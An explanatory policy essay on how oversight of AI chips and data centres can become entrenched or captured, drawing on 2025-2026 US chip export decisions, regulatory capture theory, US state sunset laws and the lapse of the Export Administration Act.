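# Sunset clauses, rotation and other safeguards against entrenchment in the oversight of AI chips and data centres

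## What compute oversight bodies do and how they become entrenched

Compute is the computing power that developers use to train and run artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Engineers often count it in operations (FLOP). For the largest models, it comes from thousands of specialised chips in data centres. The United States has restricted exports of the best of these chips to China since 2022, and the European Union attaches legal duties to AI models trained with more than a set number of operations. A compute oversight regime consists of the laws, agencies, staff, thresholds and technical tools that governments use to control or monitor AI chips and data centres.

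A compute oversight regime becomes entrenched when a rule, a body or a group of officials stays in place because it is hard to change, whether or not it still serves its purpose. Legislatures have tried several remedies in other fields. A sunset clause ends a law or an agency on a set date unless someone with authority renews it. Legislatures can also fix leaders' terms, rotate inspectors between sites, spread decisions over several bodies, or set dates and measurements that force a review. AI chips allow one more remedy, because engineers can build the expiry of a permission into the hardware. How well these remedies suit chips and data centres depends on what the oversight bodies do and how they go wrong.

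### Why chips, and the four tasks

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) bases its case for regulating compute on the fact that chips are physical objects, while data, algorithms and trained models are files that anyone who holds them can copy. A seller can refuse to hand over a chip, and officials can count chips and measure their capabilities. Large-scale training is hard to hide because it needs thousands of chips in one place and a great deal of electricity. Very few firms are involved in making the chips. American companies (mainly Nvidia and AMD) design them, TSMC in Taiwan does most of the manufacturing, and a handful of American, Japanese and Dutch firms build the machines that the factories need. The paper acknowledges that regulating compute is a poor means of controlling some dangers, such as a small specialised model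 that needs few chips.

Four tasks follow from this, and they are at very different stages.

Export licensing is the most developed form of compute oversight. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security decides whether a company may sell chips above a given performance level to buyers in listed countries. Much depends on whether officials review an application "case by case", with no expected outcome, or under a "presumption of denial", which the applicant must overcome.

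Reporting means that developers or data centre operators tell a government about large training runs or chip clusters. The EU's AI Act requires a developer to notify the European Commission when the training of a general-purpose model passes 10^25 operations. In the United States, an executive order that President Biden signed in October 2023 created a similar federal requirement at 10^26 operations. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, on his first day back in office.

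Monitoring of installed chips tracks where the chips are after they are sold and, in more ambitious versions, what they are computing. As of December 2026, this is mostly company practice. Nvidia announced on 30 November that it would require some AI data centres outside the United States to run a tool that verifies the location and identity of their chips (Associated Press, *The Nvidia scandal brings scrutiny of Chinese access to American chip technology*, 2026). A bill that would make tracking a federal requirement has not yet become law. Methods for checking workloads without exposing customers' secrets are further from being ready.

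International verification would have a joint body or a foreign government confirm that a country's chips and training runs are what that country declared. It exists only as a proposal. Sastry and colleagues discuss an international chip registry as one option. So far, governments have improvised. In 2025 American and Singaporean officials jointly inspected the premises of Megaspeed, a Singapore-based cloud company and a suspect in a smuggling inquiry. Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, has since said that his government does not enforce America's export controls, though it does not want smugglers to use the country as a conduit.

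### American chip policy in 2025 and 2026

Most of the ways a compute regulator can go wrong have occurred, or allegedly occurred, in one recent American episode.

Nvidia designed the H20 chip to fall just below the performance limits in the export rules so that it could keep selling to China. In April 2025 the Trump administration announced a ban on H20 sales, but in July it allowed them. In December 2025 it said it would also permit sales of the H200, a far more powerful Nvidia chip, and of AMD's comparable MI325X. *Congress Enters the Chip Wars* (Khawam, 2026) describes this as a break with the long-standing position that national security controls are not negotiable. David Sacks, who was advising Trump on AI, argued for this approach on the grounds that strict controls cost American firms revenue and pushed China to build its own chips, and that the United States would keep more leverage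 if Chinese AI ran on American hardware.

In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security turned the decision into a rule, moving the two chips from presumption of denial to case-by-case review. Exporters must certify, among other things, that their Chinese customers screen their own clients to exclude the military. Total shipments of each chip may not exceed half of its US sales. That cap would still allow nearly 900,000 H200-equivalent chips into China, about twice what Chinese factories were likely to produce in 2026. The US Treasury collects a 25 percent tariff on covered chips bound for China, though critics dispute the tariff's legality. Janet Egan and James Sanders, two analysts at the Center for a New American Security, doubted that anyone could verify the certifications, since buyers can move chips once they are inside China.

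In 2025 the Senate passed the GAIN AI Act as part of its defence bill. The act would have made chipmakers serve American customers before exporting to China. Negotiators dropped it from the final bill after the White House and Nvidia lobbied against it. When the House Foreign Affairs Committee took up the AI OVERWATCH Act, which would give Congress a say over chip export licences, about a dozen conservative influencers attacked it within two days. Their posts used very similar words, and two contained the same typing error. Nobody has shown who paid for the campaign, if anyone did. The committee passed the bill by 42 votes to 2.

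All this effort led to surprisingly few sales. The Commerce Department approved the export of about 880,000 of the less advanced chips to Chinese buyers, according to records cited by the Associated Press. Yet H200 sales in China made up less than 1 percent of Nvidia's data centre revenue in the second quarter of 2026, according to Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026). This was partly because Beijing told its technology companies to pause orders when the H200 first became available.

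US investigators suspect Megaspeed, which bought at least $4.6 billion worth of Nvidia servers, of diverting chips to China. In November 2026 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, admitted to an affair with a former Megaspeed executive whom US officials suspect of links to Chinese intelligence. Huang resigned on 12 November, and the board reinstated him eleven days later under pressure from Trump. On 3 December he told the Senate Banking Committee that he believed smugglers were moving computers containing Nvidia chips, after years of insisting there was no evidence of this. The Straits Times' *Nvidia chief Jensen Huang acknowledges chip smuggling in bruising Senate grilling* (2026) also reports that he confirmed Nvidia gave $25 million to Trump's White House ballroom project, a couple of months before the administration allowed the H200 sales. Nvidia and Megaspeed deny wrongdoing, Beijing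 rejects the spying allegation, and the White House denies any conflict of interest over the president's own Nvidia shares.

How much compute leaked is uncertain. Grunewald (2026), in *What’s going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, estimates that smuggled chips and chips that Chinese firms rent remotely "probably" make up almost half of China's AI compute. That figure combines smuggling, which is illegal, with remote rental, which Congress is still deciding whether to let the Commerce Department stop.

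Commerce Department staff began looking into Megaspeed in 2024. Public Trust Tracker's *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department* summarises New York Times reports, based on unnamed officials, that Nvidia's general counsel contacted those investigators in August 2025 and cited permission from the under secretary in charge. The Justice Department later took over the case at its own request. Commerce says it acted "strictly by the book", and no charges are public. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick is due to answer senators' questions about Nvidia on 17 December, according to CBS News' *Senate Banking Committee authorizes subpoena to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick* (2026).

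As of 5 December 2026, none of the pending chip bills is law. On 3 December, Tim Scott, the Banking Committee's chairman, gave the last approval congressional leaders needed to attach three of them to the annual defence bill: the AI OVERWATCH Act, the Chip Security Act on location tracking and the MATCH Act on chipmaking equipment (Faisal, 2026, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*). The text of the package was due within days, but the bills could still be dropped, as the GAIN AI Act was from last year's defence bill at the same late stage.

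### Ageing and capture

Political scientists and economists were debating regulators of this kind long before AI chips were licensed. In *Regulating Business by Independent Commission* (1955), the political scientist Marver Bernstein described a life cycle in American federal commissions, such as the one that regulated the railways. A scandal or a long campaign leads politicians to create a commission. In its youth it is zealous but inexperienced, and it faces an industry with better lawyers. The public and the politicians then lose interest. The commission settles into routine, relies on precedent and comes to want quiet relations with the regulated firms, the only people still following its work. In old age it mostly protects the industry's existing arrangements.

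In *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), the economist George Stigler treated regulation as something that industries acquire. On this account, a regulator can serve an industry from the start, not only as it ages. The state can keep out competitors, hold up prices and pay subsidies. A few firms gain a lot from each such favour, while the cost is spread across millions of people who each lose too little to organise. In one test, Stigler compared the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s. He found looser limits where farmers owned many trucks, and tighter ones where railways made short hauls and so competed directly with trucks.

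Stigler's account fits chips better than Bernstein's. The controls on AI chips are young by Bernstein's standards. They were barely four years old when the Nvidia scandal broke, and the public and Congress were clearly still paying attention. Stigler's conditions, however, are all present. The small number of chipmakers makes compute convenient to regulate, but it also means that a few companies have tens of billions of dollars at stake in one bureau's decisions and can easily organise.

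Companies press for tighter rules as well as looser ones. Khawam points out that the commercial interests of chipmakers and American AI developers diverge. Chipmakers profit from sales to China, while the developers compete with the Chinese firms that would use the chips. Some developers, including Anthropic, have endorsed restrictions on national security grounds. A bureau that tightened every rule could therefore be serving an industry as much as one that loosened them. On Stigler's theory, tightening is the more typical case because it shuts out a competitor.

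People use "capture" for almost any regulatory decision they dislike, so the term needs a test. *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014), edited by Daniel Carpenter and David Moss, defines it as the repeated or consistent steering of regulation away from the public interest and towards the interests of the regulated industry, through the intent and action of that industry. Someone who alleges capture therefore needs a defensible account of what the public interest was, evidence that policy moved away from it and towards the industry, and evidence that the industry sought the move and plausibly caused it. Carpenter and Moss also distinguish strong capture, where the public would be better off with no regulation or with a replacement, from weak capture, where the regulation still does more good than harm. They add "corrosive" capture, a type Stigler neglected, in which firms weaken the rules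 that bind them instead of using rules to keep rivals out.

The H200 decision may be a case of corrosive capture, but it does not clearly meet the requirements. The first is that policy moved away from the public interest, which is disputed. It moved towards the public interest if Sacks was right about leverage, and away from it if Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations was right that no permissive policy can be enforceable and also protect national security. The second requirement is easier to meet, because the rule moved towards what Nvidia wanted, even with a cap and a 25 percent charge. The evidence is weakest for the third, that the industry brought about the change. Nvidia lobbied against the GAIN AI Act, but so did the White House, and a president who wanted a trade bargain with China had his own reasons. A thoroughly captured bureau would also be unlikely to have banned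 the H20 in the first place. The reported contact with the Megaspeed investigators would be stronger evidence than the lobbying if it was shown to have slowed the case. At present the account rests on unnamed officials, and the case could also have been transferred to prosecutors because it had grown more serious.

### Three failures and an opposite danger

It helps to keep three failures apart, because they call for different remedies.

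Ossification is the form of entrenchment in which rules stop keeping up with the facts they were written for. Nvidia's H20 is a small example, since the company designed the chip around an export-control threshold that had not changed. Ossification can happen without anyone acting in bad faith, whereas capture by industry requires firms to press a regulator that repeatedly gives way.

The third failure is that those in power use the body for their own ends. A government that decides who may buy chips, and perhaps one day who may run a large training job, can trade that power for revenue, diplomatic concessions or favours, and can withhold permission from people it dislikes. Sastry and colleagues list the centralisation and concentration of power among the main risks of governing compute. On the evidence so far, the American case fits this failure at least as well as it fits capture. The White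 House made the decisive choices, and chip licences became a tool of trade policy and a source of income for the Treasury. Lawmakers also criticised Lutnick over the administration's refusal to add dozens of Chinese companies to a trade blacklist, according to Reuters' *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (2026).

The danger that a useful regime is too easy to dismantle weighs against all three. Biden's reporting duty lasted less than fifteen months and the H20 ban about three, and neither ended because a review had found it useless. Frequent reversals also make it harder to win allies' cooperation. The MATCH Act would press the Netherlands and Japan to restrict their own firms' sales of chipmaking equipment, but an ally has little reason to give up that business for a policy that Washington may drop within months. Over the past two years, the problem in American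 chip policy has more often been instability than the permanence that people who worry about entrenchment tend to focus on.

Remedies also conflict with each other. Letting officials rewrite rules quickly can keep the rules current, but it also gives companies more opportunity to lobby for changes. An administration with that freedom banned the H20 chip and lifted the ban within a few months, while the chip's maker had every chance to make its case. Congress can take that freedom away. The version of the AI OVERWATCH Act that left committee in January would lock its chip thresholds for at least two years, which makes them harder to lobby against but more likely to go out of date.

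Making a regulator independent of the president ought to stop a White House from using its licences to bargain. But Bernstein thought that independence was a large part of what ruined the old commissions, since a body with no political patron has nobody to protect it from the industry. An expiry date makes it easier for opponents to end the regime, because they only have to stall its renewal rather than win a vote to repeal it. Nvidia spent $5 million on the GAIN AI Act, according to Senator Jim Banks, which gives some idea of what a chipmaker will pay to keep one provision out of a bill.

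### The safeguards that Sastry and colleagues proposed

The paper that set out the case for governing compute also contained the first well-known list of limits on it. Sastry and colleagues suggest five guardrails:

1. Leave small-scale AI computing, and computing that has nothing to do with AI, out of the regime.
2. Develop and use practices and technologies that protect privacy.
3. Use compute controls only for risks that justify acting before any harm has happened.
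4. Revisit the list of controlled technologies periodically.
5. Attach substantive and procedural safeguards to every control.

The list's origin is relevant to a debate about capture because five of the paper's nineteen authors gave OpenAI, a company that such a regime would regulate, as an affiliation. Most authors came from universities and research institutes, though, and the paper includes a warning that no author necessarily agrees with every claim in it.

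The first and third guardrails work by keeping the regime small. A body that can regulate only industrial-scale computing, and only for grave risks, is less useful to a firm that wants to capture it or an official who wants to misuse it. Neither guardrail helps if the body stays within its remit but does the job badly. The fourth targets stale rules, but a required review can leave them unchanged, and much depends on what happens to a control if its review is late. The January 2026 rule shows another weakness, because it did revisit controlled technologies, yet critics of the H200 decision would call it the moment when the controls failed.

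That leaves the fifth guardrail, "procedural safeguards", as nearly the only protection against capture and political misuse. The term could mean published reasons, a right of appeal, expiry dates, fixed terms, a second signature on every licence, or all of these together. The preceding conflicts suggest that the choice among them matters more than the principle. Nothing on the list addresses the risk that a later government will scrap a regime that works.

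Later papers by some of the same researchers took up individual items. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), by Heim and several co-authors, proposed that cloud companies, which already know roughly how much computing each customer buys, keep the records and make the first checks. This would protect privacy by letting the state see less of what customers are doing, but it would also give a regulatory job to some of the largest buyers of AI chips, which several of the theories above give reasons to avoid. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), by Heim and Leonie Koessler, argued that regulators should use a compute threshold only as a first filter, to pick out models that deserve a closer look, and not to settle by itself what a developer must do. The filter can be somewhat out of date if the result is that it catches too many models, because the closer look will clear the harmless ones, but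 a dangerous model that falls below the threshold will not get a closer look.

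## Expiry dates for whole agencies: the record of US state sunset laws

Most American states have at some time set expiry dates for their own agencies, which gives this safeguard one of the longest records of any that a legislature might attach to a regulator. The Knee Regulatory Research Center's *There Goes the Sun* (2026) distinguishes the sunset clause in a single law from a general sunset law, which puts a long list of agencies on a calendar and obliges the legislature to review and renew each of them in turn. A compute regulator would need something closer to the general version, because the worry is about the whole agency and its habits. Texas has had a general sunset law since 1977.

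### How Texas reviews an agency

Texas law gives each listed agency a closing date, which the legislature can postpone by up to 12 years at a time. The current calendar lists 134 bodies. About 22 come up for review every two years, because the legislature holds regular sessions only in odd-numbered years. *Sunset in Texas* (2025), from the Texas Sunset Advisory Commission, sets out the steps, which run as follows for an agency with a closing date in 2027.

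1. The agency evaluates itself. By September 2025 it had to report on its mission and performance against criteria in the statute. It also had to list every report that the law makes it write and judge whether each is still worth writing.
2. The commission's staff carry out their own review. They take confidential comments from the public and from regulated businesses. They ask whether the state still needs the agency, whether a less restrictive method would protect people as well, whether another body does the same work, and how well the agency polices its employees' conflicts of interest. Then they publish a report.
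3. The commission holds a public hearing, where the staff present their findings, the agency responds and anyone may testify.
4. At a second meeting the commission votes on what to recommend: abolition, continuation, a merger or changes to the agency's powers. It can also order management changes that need no new law.
5. A bill to continue the agency goes through the legislature like any other. Lawmakers can strip out the recommendations or add provisions of their own, and the governor can veto the result. If no bill becomes law, the closing date stands.
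6. An agency that reaches its date keeps its full powers for one more year so that it can finish its business. After that its rules expire and its records pass to the state comptroller or to another agency that the governor chooses.

Industries could also try to capture the reviewers, so the statute restricts who can serve on the commission. It consists of five senators, five representatives and two members of the public. Neither public member may be a lobbyist for a profession under review, hold a licence from an agency under review, or own more than a tenth of a business that such an agency regulates. Legislators may not serve two full terms in a row.

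The Texas Sunset Advisory Commission has completed 603 reviews since 1977. By the count in its *Impact of Sunset Reviews*, the state has abolished 42 agencies and programmes outright (roughly 7 percent of reviews) and has merged 54 more or transferred their work (9 percent), so about five reviews in six left the agency in place. The commission credits the process with $1.1 billion in savings and extra revenue since 1985, or $17 for every dollar of its own budget. These are the commission's own estimates, and they can depend heavily on a single forecast. The latest round is expected to save $135 million over five years, but it would show a net cost without the savings that staff expect from prisons placing inmates in rehabilitation programmes faster.

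Sunset reviews mostly affect agencies that survive them. The legislature has enacted 80 percent of the commission's recommendations since 2001. One review led to an overhaul of alcohol regulation, where the law had barely changed since 1935, and cut the number of licence and permit types from 75 to 36. This is a good example of a review updating outdated law, though it came only after the sunset process had been running for four decades.

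In 2025 Texas closed its Lottery Commission. Reviewers had found that the commissioners played a passive part in critical functions and left the agency without clear direction. Bills in both chambers to continue the agency failed. A scandal also influenced the vote. In 2023 a single buying group had won a $95 million jackpot by purchasing nearly every combination of numbers. A separate law moved the lottery and the regulation of charitable bingo to the Department of Licensing and Regulation, and gave the lottery itself a new closing date in September 2029. The outcome was useful because the legislature removed a weak governing body while keeping the lottery running.

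### The record across the states

Colorado passed the first state sunset law in 1976, and 19 states followed in 1977. Daniels's *Termination, Innovation and the American States* counts 36 states with such laws by the end of 1981. Common Cause, a citizens' lobby that had promoted the idea from the start, surveyed the states that had them that year and counted 35. Stephens (1982) reported the results for the group in *The Status of Sunset in the States*. The states had reviewed nearly 1,500 agencies, closing almost one in five, modifying one in three, and renewing a little under half with few or no changes.

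Some of the closures were less impressive than they look. Mississippi scheduled sixteen agencies for review in 1980 and found that only one was still functioning. Alabama's law required a vote on every unit of government, so in 1977 its House voted on more than 200 agencies in three hours.

Terminations then slowed. Daniels gives a total of 271 six years after the first law and 325 by January 1989, which leaves only 54 for roughly the last seven years. The two totals come from different surveys, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that most terminations came from the first round of reviews. The number of agencies did not necessarily fall, since Florida closed 90 and created 104.

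By 1990 twelve states had repealed or suspended their sunset laws. Most of the twelve had part-time legislators with few staff, who struggled to do the reviews properly. Delaware, Illinois and Nevada were among the twelve, but all three had sunset programmes again by 2010.

*Sunset Legislation in the States* (Baugus and Bose, 2015) gives a more recent count of 505 reviews in eleven states, nearly all from 2005 to 2014. Legislatures ended 104 of the boards and laws under review, or 21 percent. Ohio accounts for 79 of the 104 because it reviews many tiny boards and temporary committees. Without Ohio, the share is about 11 percent.

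### What the statistical studies measure

Counting agency closures does not show whether government works better as a result, and a few economists have tried to find out. Much of the research comes from organisations that favour sunset laws or deregulation. Common Cause had campaigned for the laws it surveyed. The Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre at George Mason University, published Baugus and Bose. The most ambitious study has an author at the Cicero Institute, whose *Sunset and Cost Benefit Analysis Reforms in the State Regulatory Process* (2024) urges states to adopt sunset provisions.

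Waller (2009), in *The Expenditure Effects of Sunset Laws in State Governments*, a doctoral dissertation at Clemson University, used state spending and employment data to estimate the effect of sunset laws in general and of four types of them. Waller concluded that the laws reduce spending while increasing the services that states provide. The gain appeared to come mostly from legislators watching officials more closely, and little from closing obsolete agencies. It was strongest in states that review everything. Baugus and Bose give the opposite impression by quoting a simple comparison from the dissertation, in which states with sunset laws spend slightly less than others but the difference is not statistically significant. The two results are compatible because the simple comparison ignores other differences between states, but the favourable result depends on how well Waller's model accounted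 for those differences.

The main contribution of Baugus and Bose, who did not run a regression, is a theory of why legislatures keep sunset laws that close so few agencies. Suppose a legislature sets up a strict licensing board and the governor would prefer a lenient one. The governor runs the executive branch, so the board gradually becomes more lenient. The legislature could threaten the board's budget, but the board sits inside a large department, and nobody believes lawmakers would withhold a department's funding over one board. With an expiry date, the board closes if the legislature does nothing, so a governor who would rather have a fairly strict board than no board has to bargain. In this theory, the few closures serve mainly to keep the threat believable.

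A follow-up paper, *Get in line* (Baugus, Bose and Jacob, 2021), found some statistical evidence that "hybrid" legislatures, a type of part-time legislature, are more likely to use sunset laws. This fits the idea that lawmakers who are away for much of the year need help controlling officials who work year-round. The finding helps explain why states use the laws, but it provides little evidence about whether the public benefits.

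*An Iridescent Sunset* (Quandt and Jones, 2026) makes the largest claims. It examines the effect of sunset provisions on state economic output, using data from 1963 to 2022. Its first method, difference-in-differences, compares the change in output after a state adopts a sunset law with the change over the same years in states that have not adopted one. This method assumes that output in the two groups would otherwise have moved in parallel, after adjusting for certain other differences. By this estimate, the laws raised output by $14,000 per person, or 59.8 percent. The second method, synthetic control, compares an adopting state with a combination of other states whose output closely tracked its own before adoption. Only Tennessee's result was robust under this method, with a gain of about $3,000 per person.

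Quandt also wrote a brief on this study for the Archbridge Institute, so it is not independent confirmation. The brief is more cautious, reporting an average gain of about 27 percent within ten years of adoption, with improvement tapering off after about five. Some groups of adopters show small or negative effects, and the average becomes "meaningfully smaller" when the analysis excludes poorly matched states. Quandt interprets the tapering as a sign that early reviews clear a backlog of useless agencies, after which the surviving agencies learn how to pass reviews. The Cicero Institute's *New Research* calls the same pattern a one-time "cleaning house".

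The backlog explanation is plausible, and the decline in closures after 1982 supports it, but the economic estimates are far too large to take at face value. The median state reviewed ten agencies a year, many of them minor licensing boards, and these reviews seem very unlikely to have raised a state's output by a quarter, let alone by more than half. One possible reason for the large estimates is that Alaska, Louisiana, New Mexico, Oklahoma, Texas and Wyoming all adopted sunset laws between 1976 and 1979, just as a steep rise in oil prices was making producing states richer. An oil boom would also produce gains that arrive early and fade, and unless the controls fully account for it, the method would attribute some of those gains to sunset laws. Tennessee's result does not have this problem, but Tennessee also makes individual rules expire, so its result is weak evidence about the effect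 of expiry dates for agencies.

These studies measure spending, output or how often states use the laws, but none measures capture. *Analyzing the Effectiveness of State Regulatory Review*, a comparison of all fifty states, found that sunset provisions were the most effective way to reduce the amount of regulation. An agency that dropped a useful rule under industry pressure would count as a success by that measure.

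### Whether an expiry date prevents capture

The argument for sunset laws is that they force an agency on comfortable terms with its industry to defend itself periodically to outsiders. This has worked in some cases. In 1979 the *Miami Herald* reported that Florida's medical board was failing to discipline irresponsible doctors. A sunset review confirmed this, and the legislature tightened the procedures. Almost half of the states Stephens surveyed said their reviews had led to a requirement for public members on boards that the profession had often controlled. A third reported that agencies had made improvements before their reviews began.

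But most people who turn up for a review have something at stake. In 70 percent of the states the average hearing drew 25 people or fewer, and a third of the officials whom Stephens surveyed heard only from licensed professionals. The officials said that legislators rejected reviewers' advice mainly because of pressure from professional associations. The Texas branch of Common Cause compared campaign contributions in 1979 with the fate of the commission's recommendations, and found that the two professions whose agencies escaped the most reforms, lawyers and estate agents, were also the biggest donors. This correlation covers only a handful of professions and proves little by itself.

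North Carolina is the clearest case of a state repealing its sunset law under pressure. In 1981 its reviewers recommended changes to the boards that oversee lawyers and doctors. Both professions objected strongly, and the legislature removed the review commission's staff and repealed the automatic termination of agencies. Lawmakers had also complained about the cost and time of the reviews. Colorado and Maryland faced similar complaints and pressure but repaired their laws instead.

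Sunset bills also attract amendments. An important agency will close if its bill fails, so the bill is one of the few that lawmakers can expect to reach a final vote, and anyone with a favourite amendment will try to attach it. The Texas Public Policy Foundation, a conservative think tank that wants a smaller state government, complains that special interests have used these "must pass" bills to expand agencies. It proposes to repeal the provisions that make the bills necessary, confine the commission mainly to deciding which agencies to close or merge, and send all policy changes through the ordinary committees. The foundation judges the process by how much government it removes, so it would count a new enforcement power as a failure even if the review had shown a need for one. Its description of the incentive is still correct, and the complaint is notable because it comes from people who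 would like more agencies to close.

An unrelated dispute can also block a must-pass bill. In 2009 Democrats in the Texas House spent the last days of the session slowly debating minor bills to block a voter identification bill. The delay also killed the legislation to continue five agencies, including the transportation and insurance departments, though hardly anyone wanted Texas to go without a transportation department. Governor Rick Perry called a special session in July, and lawmakers took about two days to extend the agencies for two years. The deadline had forced them to act, but nobody examined in those two days whether the agencies were doing their jobs.

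Baugus and Bose expected to find that legislators use sunset reviews mainly to extract donations and favours. They looked for signs such as committees more partisan than the full legislature, or party leaders taking a direct part. Only one of the 25 states with enough information had both. They concluded that favours are incidental, because an opportunity that comes once a decade is too small to explain why a legislature would adopt a sunset law. They may be right about the motive, but they did not collect the data on donations and amendments needed to show whether lobbying damages renewal bills. Gersen (2007), in *Temporary Legislation*, accepts that expiring laws have a potential "dark side" in politics but argues that they should be the normal choice in certain well-defined fields.

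Much of the disagreement depends on whether the regulated industry wants its regulator to survive. Barbers, estate agents and doctors generally do, because a licensing board keeps out competitors. George Stigler described this kind of capture, and an expiry date works against it by making the industry win a vote to keep its protection. A chipmaker that loses sales to export controls has the opposite interest, so an expiry date gives it an opportunity to get rid of its regulator. The AI developers that favour the controls would probably lobby for renewal, but a safeguard against capture should not depend on one group of companies outspending another.

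### Choosing the interval

States have set intervals of anything from four to twelve years, mostly by trial and error. A simple model, offered purely as an illustration, shows what the choice depends on. Suppose that the harm from outdated rules is zero just after a renewal and then grows by *d* every year. Over an interval of *T* years it averages *dT*/2 a year. Suppose also that each renewal costs *K*, which is the cost of the review plus the probability of an accidental lapse multiplied by the loss that a lapse would cause. Spread over the interval, that comes to *K*/*T* a year. The average yearly cost is therefore

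*C*(*T*) = *dT*/2 + *K*/*T*

A longer interval raises the first term and lowers the second. The cost is lowest where the slope, *d*/2 − *K*/*T*², equals zero, which gives

*T* = √(2*K*/*d*)

Suppose *d* is 2, and a review costs 4 and carries a 5 percent chance of a lapse that would do 100 units of damage. Then *K* is 4 + 5 = 9, and the best interval is 3 years, at an average cost of 6 a year. If a lapse would do 640 units of damage, *K* rises to 4 + 32 = 36 and the best interval to 6 years. Small errors in the interval add little to the average cost. With *K* at 9, a four-year interval costs 6.25 a year, but the twelve years that Texas usually allows would cost 12.75.

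The states' adjustments fit this logic. Half of the states surveyed by Common Cause complained that reviews took too much time. A typical review took about 500 hours of staff work and cost nearly $12,000, not adjusted for inflation. Colorado responded in 1981 by lengthening its cycle from six years to ten, and Stephens recommended eight to ten years for states that were adding larger agencies.

The formula assumes that each renewal brings the rules up to date, so it fails if renewal is a formality. When lawmakers merely move the date, as Texas did in 2009, the harm keeps growing. Over twelve years, with *d* at 2, it averages 12 a year whether the legislature renews every three years or never. With *K* at 9, renewing every three years adds another 3 a year with no benefit, so unless renewal includes a real review, the best policy would be to have no expiry date.

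### Fit for a chip-licensing or data-centre agency

For chip licensing, both quantities in the model are large. Chips improve quickly, so a performance threshold can do harm within a year or two of its last revision, which favours short intervals. A lapse would also do lasting harm, because exporters could ship chips that no later law could bring back, and this favours long intervals. A single expiry date for the whole agency cannot meet both needs. It makes more sense to review the thresholds often and keep the old ones in force until new ones replace them, which removes the risk of a lapse. In the example, *K* would fall to 4, the cost of the review alone, and the best interval would fall to two years.

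The bargaining theory applies only partly to chip controls. An expiry date would give Congress leverage over a president who used chip licences for other purposes, but only if the president wanted to keep the licensing power. The present White House gets revenue and diplomatic influence from that power, so the threat of letting it expire might work. Congress also needs this leverage less than a part-time state legislature does, because it meets every year and can attach conditions to the annual defence bill.

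Reviewers would find a chip regulator harder to assess than a barbers' board. Almost half of the states told Stephens that they lacked adequate measures of what their agencies achieved, and an export control's success is especially hard to measure because it consists of chips not reaching certain places. Much of the evidence would also be secret. Texas has a small precedent for this. Its statute bars the commission from discussing an agency's cybersecurity weaknesses in public and has the staff brief members separately. If too much of a review were handled this way, reviewers would have to rely on what the agency and the chipmakers chose to tell them.

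For chip licensing, the best part of the Texas design is therefore the review: a self-evaluation, an outside staff with conflict-of-interest rules, a published report and a hearing, on a date the agency cannot postpone. The licensing power should continue if Congress fails to act, because Congress let an earlier legal basis for export controls, the Export Administration Act, lapse more than once. If lawmakers insist on a closing date, they should copy the Texas wind-down year, during which the agency keeps its full powers. That year would work better in Washington than in Austin, where it ends before the next regular session begins.

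A new agency to monitor data centres is a better candidate for a true expiry date. Nobody yet knows whether such monitoring would be worth its cost or its intrusion on customers' privacy, and there is no established regime to lose. Developers could start an undeclared training run during a gap in monitoring. That would be a real loss, but a later law could restore inspections because the data centres would still be there. Congress would need to decide in advance who gets the agency's files when it closes. In Texas, a closed agency's files can go to the comptroller. That arrangement works for lottery records but is much less suitable for records of what every large AI company has been computing.

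## What happens when a control law lapses

Congress let the Export Administration Act of 1979 expire, leaving American export licensing without a working statute of its own from 1994 to 2018, apart from about ten months. Presidents kept the licensing rules in force during the lapse by declaring a national emergency. Few other regulators have kept working for so long after their statute expired. The Act covered dual-use goods, meaning civilian products that also have military uses, including AI chips.

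### Short renewals, then none

Congress put expiry dates on export controls from the beginning. The first comprehensive peacetime law, passed in 1949, was due to end in 1951. Congress renewed it seven times by 1965, with hardly any changes, while the Soviet threat seemed to change little. Renewal became harder once exporters began to complain that European and Japanese rivals faced looser rules. The 1969 law that replaced it lapsed in 1976, and President Ford kept the controls in force under a wartime statute from 1917.

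The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), passed in 1977, took over that role. It lets a president who has declared an emergency over a foreign threat regulate or prohibit transactions in property in which a foreign country or national has an interest. Presidents used it to keep export controls in force when the 1979 Act lapsed in 1983, 1984 and 1990 (Fergusson, Kerr and Casey, 2021, *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Act*).

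The Act expired again on 30 June 1994, and Clinton kept the export controls in force by emergency order. In *Message to the Congress on Continuation of Export Control Regulations*, Clinton (1994) warned that without the order foreigners would have "unrestricted access" to American products and technology, and promised to end the order once Congress renewed the Act. Congress revived the Act within days, but only until 20 August. Clinton then signed a second order, which lasted more than six years.

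In November 2000 Congress renewed the Act until August 2001. President George W. Bush ended the old emergency in April 2001, and his *Letter to Congressional Leaders Transmitting the Final Report on the National Emergency* described it as "caused by the lapse of the Export Administration Act of 1979". On 17 August, three days before the Act expired for the last time, he declared a new emergency, and the export rules depended on it for the next 17 years.

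Congress tried several times to replace the Act, and the bills often had enough support to pass. The House passed a rewrite in 1996, but a Senate committee held one hearing and dropped it. In 1999 the same committee approved another version 20 to 0, but several senators had security concerns, and the bill never reached a floor vote. The full Senate passed a third version 85 to 14 in September 2001. House committees then heavily amended their own version, against the administration's wishes, and the full House never voted on it.

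The Congressional Research Service's *The Export Administration Act* describes two camps in these debates, one that wanted looser controls to promote exports and one that worried about national security. Neither had to accept the other's bill, because the existing rules stayed in force without new legislation. The service's *Export Administration Act of 1979 Reauthorization* listed continued emergency authority among lawmakers' options, so by then letting the law lapse had become another way to run the system.

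### What the emergency basis lacked

An exporter in 1995 would have noticed little change, since the same bureau applied the same regulations, but enforcement was weaker. The maximum penalties under IEEPA were substantially lower than those in the Act. The Commerce Department's agents lost their own powers to make arrests, carry firearms and execute search warrants, and had to become special deputy US marshals to regain them.

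IEEPA also had no explicit rule protecting confidential information in licence applications, which made it easier for outsiders to demand the files. The Wisconsin Project on Nuclear Arms Control, a non-profit research group, sued for licensing records, but a federal appeals court sided with the Commerce Department in 2003. Companies accused of joining foreign boycotts argued that the department no longer had authority over them, and they lost too. IEEPA was a weaker legal basis for the controls, but it survived these challenges. The lapse also hurt American diplomacy, because US officials were urging former Soviet states to pass export control laws while the American law had expired.

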